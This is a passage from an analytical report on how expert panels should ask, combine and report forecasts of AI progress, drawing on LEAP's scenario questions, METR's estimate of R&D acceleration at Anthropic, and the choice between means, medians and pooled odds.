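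An expert who agrees with Naam could give rapid progress on the index a 60% chance and LEAP's rapid scenario a 10% chance without contradiction. The headline should therefore name the index. If the organisers publish the 60% as "the chance of rapid AI progress", they repeat FRI's mistake of November 2025, although with a better-defined number.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

AI companies hold some of the best evidence on the pace of progress. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to interviews, internal data and scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3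 or 3 times. It guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that progress on AECI since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

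The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the trend with different sets of models and finds that the points also fit a sudden jump with Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

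dprkay gives METR's recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. The table applies the illustrative cut-offs to METR's estimates, assuming the same earlier rate each time.

| Estimated acceleration | Points a year | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times (lowest alternative analysis) | 16.5 | Moderate |
| 1.4 times (all developers' models) | 21 | Rapid |
| 1.9 times (main benchmark estimate) | 28.5 | Rapid |
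| 2.9 times (highest alternative analysis) | 43.5 | Rapid |

Most of these figures point to rapid progress, but a sceptic could defend "moderate" without disputing any of the data. The scores are also Anthropic's own, and Forecasting AI Futures warns that a company may tune its models to its internal tests, which would raise its scores above Epoch's independent ones.

Outsiders can't settle the argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine the evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives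 the acceleration could help others go faster too. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but it means forecasters can't check METR's conclusion for themselves.

A company's public statement would be a worse basis for resolving a question. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that it had already passed two. METR calculated 1.97 for one of the main indicators, using figures from that version. METR also judged, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. A question that relied on the public statement would have resolved to "no"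 without showing how close the speedup was to two.

METR's estimate could settle a question about pace if the question's wording made METR's judgement decisive. This would be a form of panel resolution, with a small and unusually well-informed panel, and would have the same weaknesses. Experts would have to predict how METR will weigh ambiguous evidence and whether Anthropic will give it access again. Any Anthropic employees among the experts surveyed might already know the answer. This would work better if METR agreed on the cut-offs beforehand and promised to publish which range its estimate fell into, even if it couldn't publish the reasons. For a question meant to last until 2030, a public index is the safer choice, with METR's findings as additional evidence.

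### From next year's index to a scenario in 2030

Organisers can combine a measurement, which might not capture what matters, with a scenario that nobody can score for years by asking experts how one affects the likelihood of the other. They can do this with a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome assuming something else happens first. FRI has developed a method called conditional trees, in which experts look for near-term events that would change their minds about a distant outcome, then forecast the outcome with and without each event.

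Suppose the near-term event is that the best ECI score rises by more than 20 points during 2027, and the distant outcome is LEAP's rapid scenario at the end of 2030. Two experts each give the scenario a 20% chance.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the index rises more than 20 points in 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of the rapid scenario if it does | 50% | 26% |
| Chance of the rapid scenario if it doesn't | 10% | 18% |

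Each expert's overall probability is the average of her two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each case is. For A this is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%, and for B it is 0.25 × 26% + 0.75 × 18% = 20%. A direct question would therefore show no disagreement between them, but the conditional questions show that A treats the index as a strong sign of what is coming, while B, who may share Naam's doubts, changes her estimate much less in response to it. If A had answered the direct question with 35%, the organisers could also have pointed out that her answers were inconsistent.

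Organisers can use the quadratic penalty to compare indicators. Both experts now expect a penalty of 0.16 on the 2030 question. A expects that learning what the index did in 2027 will lower her penalty to 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.09 = 0.13 on average, a reduction of 0.03. For B the expected reduction is only 0.0012, so the indicator is 25 times as useful to A. Organisers can calculate this reduction for many candidate questions and keep those with the largest reductions across the panel.

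The tree can branch again. If the index rises by more than 20 points, A might next look at household robots, which the index doesn't measure. She gives a 40% chance that by the end of 2028 a robot will reliably do most common chores. If it does, she puts the rapid scenario at 80%, and if it doesn't, at 30%. The weighted average of these is the 50% in her first branch (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30%).

In early 2028 the organisers can score both experts on whether the index rose, but not yet on what they think it means. Only one of each expert's two conditional forecasts will ever count, because the other assumes something that didn't happen. A proper scoring rule still rewards honesty on both, since an expert doesn't know in advance which one will count. The tree provides evidence sooner, but the organisers still need a vote or some other way to judge the scenario in 2030.

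A conditional forecast also doesn't show what causes what. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a bad economy may be more likely after the opposition wins an election, but only because voters turned to the opposition when the economy was already bad. Similarly, experts might think rapid progress is more likely if governments pass strict AI laws because rapid progress would alarm governments into passing them, not because the laws would speed up AI.

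*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how much one indicator can change people's forecasts. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues interpreted METR's findings as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given that much acceleration by November a chance of under 4%. They kept the model but discarded the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the date moved later, because progress since then looked less steep.

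The forecasters had good reason to change their minds, but they worked out what the indicator meant only after seeing it. The indicator was also an estimate that could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If they had published forecasts in August conditional on the indicator's value, readers could have compared the change in November with those forecasts.

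## What should a panel ask, and how should it combine and report the answers?

A panel that wants both to learn what experts believe and to score them has to ask separate questions for each purpose. titotal's critique of LEAP's 2025 question ends with a proposal for doing this, in which the expert first gives her own probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress. Then she gives the chance that each will be the panel's most common answer, and the percentage of the panel that will agree with her if each one comes true. The five questions below extend this proposal with a comprehension check and a forecast that can be tested against a published measurement.

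### Five questions

Experts read the scenario descriptions first, and the form keeps a short summary of them on screen while they answer.

> Question 1. In your own opinion, how likely is each of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios to be the closest match to AI capabilities on 31 December 2030? Anything below the slow scenario counts as slow, including no progress at all. Please do not predict what other people will say. Your three answers must add up to 100%.

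> Question 2. Dana is certain that progress will be moderate. She is also certain that 55% of the panel will vote "rapid" and 45% "moderate". What should she enter for "rapid" if we ask for (a) her own probability of rapid progress, (b) the probability that "rapid" will get the most votes, and (c) the percentage of the panel that will vote "rapid"?

> Question 3. In December 2030 we will ask this panel which scenario best matches AI capabilities at that time. How likely is each scenario to get the most votes? Your three answers should allow for the chance that the panel gets it wrong, and they must add up to 100%. If scenarios tie, we will draw lots.

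> Question 4. Suppose that in December 2030 you think progress has been slow. What percentage of the panel do you expect to vote "rapid"? What if you think it has been moderate? What if you think it has been rapid? If several percentages seem possible, give their average, weighting each by how likely you think it is.

> Question 5. How likely is it that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise by more than 20 points between 31 December 2026 and 31 December 2027?

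The correct answers about Dana are 0%, 100% and 55%, so an expert who treats any two of the questions as the same will get at least one wrong.

titotal's version of Question 4 asks how many panellists will agree with the expert. That is enough with two options. With three, an expert who expects 65% of the panel to recognise moderate progress hasn't told the organisers how the other 35% will divide between "slow" and "rapid". Question 4 therefore asks about the "rapid" vote in every case. Experts seem able to handle questions of this kind. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP asked for many forecasts that assumed a particular AI scenario.

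Question 5 needs the same rules on eligible models, data editions and rescaling as the four-year index question, with a data deadline of 31 March 2028. If Epoch AI stops updating the index before the end of 2027, the organisers cancel the question.

Question 1, the direct question, comes before any mention of votes because an expert who has just predicted her colleagues' answers may carry that number over into her own. The check has to follow Question 1 for the same reason, so it can't stop her from misreading that question. The form should therefore show her the correct answers about Dana, explain them in a line or two, and let her change her answer to Question 1. The organisers keep both her original and revised answers. The index question comes last because its 20-point threshold might suggest how fast the organisers expect AI to improve.

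A commenter on titotal's post pointed out that surveys often ask about other people to make it easier for respondents to be honest. Question 3 leaves some room for this, since an expert who is embarrassed to give rapid progress 60% as her own view may still predict that her colleagues will choose it. Her answers to Question 4 will help show whether she expects them to be wrong.

| Question | What settles it | When |
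|---|---|---|
| 1. Own probabilities | Nothing that everyone will accept | Never |
| 2. Comprehension check | The known answers | At once |
| 3. Scenario with the most votes | The panel's vote | December 2030 |
| 4. "Rapid" vote in each case | The panel's vote | December 2030 |
| 5. Rise in the index | Epoch AI's data | By spring 2028 |

titotal counts both questions about the panel as scoreable. For Question 3 that is straightforward, since it asks for probabilities of an outcome that anyone can check. Question 4 is more awkward. Only one of an expert's three forecasts will count, and her own vote in 2030 decides which, so she could vote for whichever scenario makes her forecast look best. The organisers should offer little or no money for it.

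### From a belief to a vote and back

An expert's answers to Questions 1 and 4 imply what share of the panel she expects to vote "rapid", by the same formula used to work back from LEAP's 23%. If *p* is the probability she gives to rapid progress, *m* is the share she expects to vote "rapid" overall, and *a* and *b* are the shares she expects if rapid progress does and doesn't happen, then with only two options *m* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, so *p* = (*m* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). For example, if she expects 90% and 20% in those two cases and answers 36.1% when asked for the overall share, *p* is 0.161/0.7, or 23%.

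This works well only if she thinks the panel can tell the two cases apart. With voting shares of 90% and 20%, an error of one percentage point in *m* changes the recovered belief by 1.4 points. With shares of 60% and 40%, the change is five points, because *a* − *b* is only 0.2. Suppose she believes 23% and rounds her expected share to the nearest 10%. With the 90/20 shares, she rounds 36.1% up to 40%, and the formula gives a belief of 29%. With the 60/40 shares, she rounds 44.6% down to 40%, and the formula gives a belief of zero.

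Errors in the voting shares matter too, especially errors in *b* when rapid progress is unlikely. In the 90/20 example, raising *b* by one point lowers the recovered belief by 1.1 points, while raising *a* by one point lowers it by 0.3. But an expert has probably thought much less about how many of her colleagues would announce rapid progress by mistake than about whether they would recognise it.

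With three scenarios the gap between belief and vote can be larger. The next expert considers moderate progress very likely.

| Scenario | Her belief | "Rapid" vote if it happens | Contribution to the expected vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 15% | 5% | 0.75 points |
| Moderate | 80% | 15% | 12 points |
| Rapid | 5% | 65% | 3.25 points |
| Total | 100% | | 16 points |

She should answer a share question with 16%, about three times the probability she gives to rapid progress. Most of that 16% comes from the moderate case, in which she expects a few colleagues to be too impressed.

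The organisers can't work out her belief in rapid progress from that 16% without her other answers. With the same voting shares, an expert who gives slow, moderate and rapid progress 40%, 50% and 10% would also answer 16%. Her belief in rapid progress could be anywhere from about 2% to 18%, depending on how she divides the rest between slow and moderate. They could narrow this down by asking for the votes for all three scenarios in each case, but they would be collecting nine numbers to estimate beliefs they can ask for directly with Question 1.

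### Checking the answers against each other

The formula is more useful as a check. Once the expert has answered Question 4, the form can calculate her expected share and show it to her: "Your answers imply that about 16% of the panel will vote 'rapid'. Is that what you expect?" If she is surprised, she can change whichever answer was wrong. LEAP would also get a figure to compare with its 2025 results without asking another full question.

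Some people will click "yes" without thinking. To find out how many, the organisers could ask a random quarter of the panel to type in the share before seeing the calculation. Large gaps between the typed and calculated figures would suggest that people answer share questions badly without help, which would also be useful for interpreting the 2025 results.

Question 3 is harder to check, because an average share doesn't say how often "rapid" will come first. But it does set a limit. To win among three options, "rapid" needs at least a third of the votes. If the expert in the table expects 15% on average when progress is moderate, "rapid" can reach a third at most 45% of the time in that case, since more than that would push the average above 15%. The same reasoning gives at most 15% in the slow case. Her probability that "rapid" gets the most votes therefore can't exceed

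0.15 × 15% + 0.80 × 45% + 0.05 × 100% = 43%

Someone who gives rapid progress a 5% chance can answer 30% without contradicting herself if she thinks the panel could overreact. An answer of 50% contradicts what she has already entered.

Organisers could make Question 4 easier to score by replacing "you think progress has been rapid" with "'rapid' gets the most votes". An expert's own vote would then no longer decide which of her forecasts counts. But *p* in the formula would become the probability that the panel chooses "rapid", so the calculation would check Question 3 instead of Question 1.

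It seems better to leave Question 1 unscored. The organisers could reward honest answers to it by scoring the calculated share, and under squared error this wouldn't discourage honesty, because honest answers produce the mean that the expert expects. But the reward would be weak. If *a* is 65% and *b* is 15%, an expert who misstates her belief by ten points changes the calculated share by five points and raises her expected penalty by 0.0025, a quarter of the increase she would face if the organisers could score the belief itself. An expert who knows about the rule may also start thinking about her colleagues while she answers Question 1.

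When an expert's answers are inconsistent, the organisers should go back to the expert before they change or delete anything. In their study of AI's economic effects, Karger and colleagues checked whether each person's scenario probabilities added up to 100% and whether the forecasts for individual scenarios fitted the overall forecast. They invited people whose answers failed a check to revise them. If someone didn't, the researchers kept or dropped the forecasts depending on the kind of inconsistency. These steps made little difference to the combined results. They matter more for judging individuals, because an uncorrected typing error in 2026 could count against a good forecaster in 2030.

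Experts who get the question about Dana wrong should stay in the results too. The organisers can publish the figures with and without their answers. If the two versions differ a lot, readers will know that misreading has affected the headline figure.

### Means, medians and pooled odds

For Questions 1 and 3, the mean is the most convenient headline figure because the three means always add up to 100%, while the medians may not. In the 2026 economic study, the medians for all experts were 30% for slow, 50% for moderate and 10% for rapid, which add up to 90%. In LEAP's February 2026 wave, they were 23.7%, 50.2% and 20%, which add up to 93.9%. Dividing each median by the total would bring the sum to 100%, but the results would no longer be medians. For example, the economic study's 10% would become 11%, which isn't the middle answer.

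The median is still worth publishing next to the mean. Economists in the economic study gave "rapid" a mean of 14% and a median of 10%, and the gap shows that the answers are lopsided.

Another method, pooling odds, gives more weight to very low and very high answers. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 20% becomes 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The organisers take the geometric mean of everyone's odds and convert it back into a probability. The table uses the five experts' answers from the start of this report (5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 70%), then changes only the lowest.

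| Lowest answer | Mean | Median | Pooled odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 20% | 21% |
| 1% | 26% | 20% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 20% | 11% |
| 0% | 26% | 20% | 0% |

Someone who moves from 5% to 0.1% has changed her mind a great deal, and only pooled odds reflect that change. According to an analysis published by AI Impacts, this is an advantage in theory, but it helps only if extreme answers can be taken at face value. There is reason to doubt that they can, because FRI's extinction forecasts changed so much when people answered in odds instead of percentages.

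The bottom row shows a worse problem, since one expert who writes 0% can pull the pooled forecast to 0% whatever everybody else answers. AI Impacts couldn't pool odds in its survey of AI researchers because, for nearly every year, many of the fitted forecasts were practically 0% or 100%. Organisers can replace zeros with a minimum, but then the minimum affects the result. In the table, treating a zero as 1% gives a panel forecast of 16%, and treating it as 0.1% gives 11%. With several sceptics on the panel, the forecast for a scenario question would depend heavily on the organisers' arbitrary choice of minimum.

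AI Impacts chose the median for its own forecasts of when AI will automate work, but had "very low" confidence that the median was better than the mean. In each example it examined, the median also produced a more confident forecast, with the probability concentrated in fewer years.

The evidence that combining forecasts helps is stronger than the evidence for any one way of combining them. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in its 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. If the panel's members have also predicted how the panel would currently answer, the organisers can add a pivoted or "surprisingly popular" result, but they should publish it next to the plain mean so that readers can see how much the correction changes the result.

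A panel that asks for percentiles also has to choose how to combine them. Karger and colleagues asked experts for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of US economic growth. For their main results, they took the median of each percentile separately. For economists, this gave a range of 1.2% to 5.5% a year up to 2030 in the rapid scenario. They also fitted a distribution to each person's answers and averaged the distributions, which gave 1.2% to 6.4%. The wider range includes disagreement between economists as well as each one's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues cite evidence that medians may be more accurate, so it makes sense to use medians for the forecast and the averaged distribution to show how much the experts disagree.

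### One average, two camps

Suppose all 100 experts on one panel give rapid progress a 25% chance, while on another panel 70 experts say 10% and 30 say 60%. The mean is 25% on both panels, but nobody on the second panel believes anything close to that. The second panel's median is 10%, which is the larger group's answer and doesn't reflect the smaller group's.

AI Impacts found an example of this in its 2023 survey. Many researchers put the chance of every occupation being automated by 2080 and by 2100 close to zero, and many others put it close to 100%, with fewer in between. The same researchers' forecasts for the automation of every task didn't split this way. A single average for occupations would give readers the false impression that researchers were unsure, when many were confident but disagreed.

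Reporting the range of the middle half of the answers is a good start. On the divided panel it would run from 10% to 60%, which shows readers that the experts disagree. But a panel whose members were spread evenly across that range could produce the same result, so the organisers should also publish a histogram of all the answers. If there are two clusters, the organisers can compare the written reasons from each to see whether the members disagree about AI or one group read the scenarios differently.

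Forecasters far from the median may also turn out to be right. LEAP's median forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming problems, were low, but the Forecasting Research Institute reported that a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to reach at least 60% by 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts AI's score at 53% by the end of 2025. Anyone who saw only LEAP's median would have missed the forecasts that were closest.

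### Should better forecasters count for more?

Todd, himself a LEAP panellist, compared forecasts from the past 18 months with what happened. AI experts underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters and the public underestimated it more. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was well above the panel's average but still much too low.

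According to Todd, the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, what they predicted within six months took six to 18 months. That is a generous standard, since 18 months is three times as long as they said. Loose public predictions are also harder to score than numbers entered on a form.

The 2022 tournament supports giving experts more weight than superforecasters on AI, where experts gave the actual benchmark results more than twice the probability that superforecasters did. Across all 38 questions with known answers, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which was right for AI but not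 for hydrogen. The experts' better record on AI may therefore be partly due to enthusiasm for their own subject, which helps only while the subject is doing well.

Giving some groups more weight than others would hardly change a scenario forecast. In the economic study, superforecasters put the chance that "rapid" would be the panel's most common answer at 12.6% on average, economists at 14.0% and the public at 18.1%. Any weighted average of these figures would fall between 12.6% and 18.1%.

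Weighting individuals could matter more than weighting groups, because people within each group disagree much more than the groups do. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the LEAP forecasters who were most accurate on questions such as the programming benchmark, and then see what they believe about other topics. This is worth doing, but the number of questions can make the evidence look stronger than it is. An expert who is optimistic about everything in AI will have beaten a cautious colleague on mathematics, programming and revenue. Those successes all reflect the same fast trend, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three. If the trend slows, the forecasters with the best records could all be wrong.

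Skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Todd notes that most forecasters, including many who badly underestimated progress on benchmarks, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. In the tournament, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. Organisers should enter their own trend-line forecast in Question 5. If an expert can't beat it over several years, organisers have little reason to give her answer extra weight.

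The headline result should therefore give everyone equal weight, with a weighted version beside it. The organisers need to choose the weighting formula before they see the answers to Question 1. Otherwise they could try several and keep the one whose result they liked. Question 5 will provide a first score in 2028, but one yes/no outcome is very weak evidence of skill, so the weights should stay nearly equal until the panel has been scored on many more questions.

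### What to print beside the number

The economic study used a majority question, but in the public summary Karger and colleagues wrote, without mentioning the panel, that economists "assign a 14% chance to an exceptionally rapid-progress scenario materializing". Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* also didn't mention the panel when it repeated another figure from the study, a 61% probability of moderate or rapid progress.

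This error is smaller than LEAP's original one, because a majority question at least produces a probability, but it can still matter. Suppose an economist expects the panel to be wrong 10% of the time, whether or not progress is rapid. If she gives a 14% chance that the panel will choose "rapid", her own probability of rapid progress is (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. Reporting it as 14% would misstate her belief.

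Journalists can't be expected to look up the wording in an appendix, so it has to travel with the number. The exact question should appear in the same chart or sentence as the result, including any condition. A percentage of votes should never become a "chance" or a "probability" on its way into a headline, a chart title or a press release. For the questions above, with invented results, a short report could read:

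> We asked 200 experts for the probability that AI capabilities at the end of 2030 will be closest to each of three scenarios. On average, they gave the rapid scenario 20%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 8% to 30%. We also asked them to predict how the same panel would vote in 2030, and on average they gave a 26% chance that "rapid" would get the most votes. The 171 experts who passed our comprehension check gave the rapid scenario an average of 19%.

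The report should link to the scenarios and give the dates on which people answered, since a major release can make a forecast look outdated within weeks. It should give the median alongside the mean if the two differ much.

For forecasts of dates, AI Impacts suggests publishing two points, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103 for its combined forecast of full automation, rather than only the year in which the chance reaches 50%. It also suggests describing the spread. The middle half of the researchers' forecasts for 2048 ran from 1% to 60%, so a reader who saw only the 20% would miss how much they disagreed.

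### What to drop first

All this takes time that experts may not have. LEAP's experts typically need seven to nine minutes for each forecasting question, so the five questions here would fill a whole monthly survey, although experts would read the scenarios only once and the check about Dana is short. The economic study took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour for up to ten hours. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) finished. The length can't be the only reason so few finished, since many people ignore any invitation, but a survey that only the most interested experts complete may not represent the rest.

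titotal suggests dropping one of the two questions about the panel if the full set is too complicated. Question 4 should go first. It asks experts to imagine three futures and the reactions of their colleagues in each, and at most one of the answers will ever count. The organisers don't have to lose it completely. They could put it to a random third of the panel, which would still show roughly how much experts trust one another's judgement. They would lose the consistency check for everyone else.

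The organisers should cut Question 3 next. They would then have no forecast of the panel's 2030 vote to score, but they could still score the answers to Question 5, and sooner. Without either panel question, most experts would have nothing to confuse with Question 1, so the organisers could also cut the check about Dana.

That leaves the direct question and the index question, which together ask for four numbers. Even a very short survey should keep the direct question, because the organisers can't reliably work out the answer from anything else. They could ask both in every wave and add the questions about the panel once a year. Most of the experts would already know the scenarios by then. The wording of Question 1 should stay the same each time so that a change in the answers reflects a change of mind.
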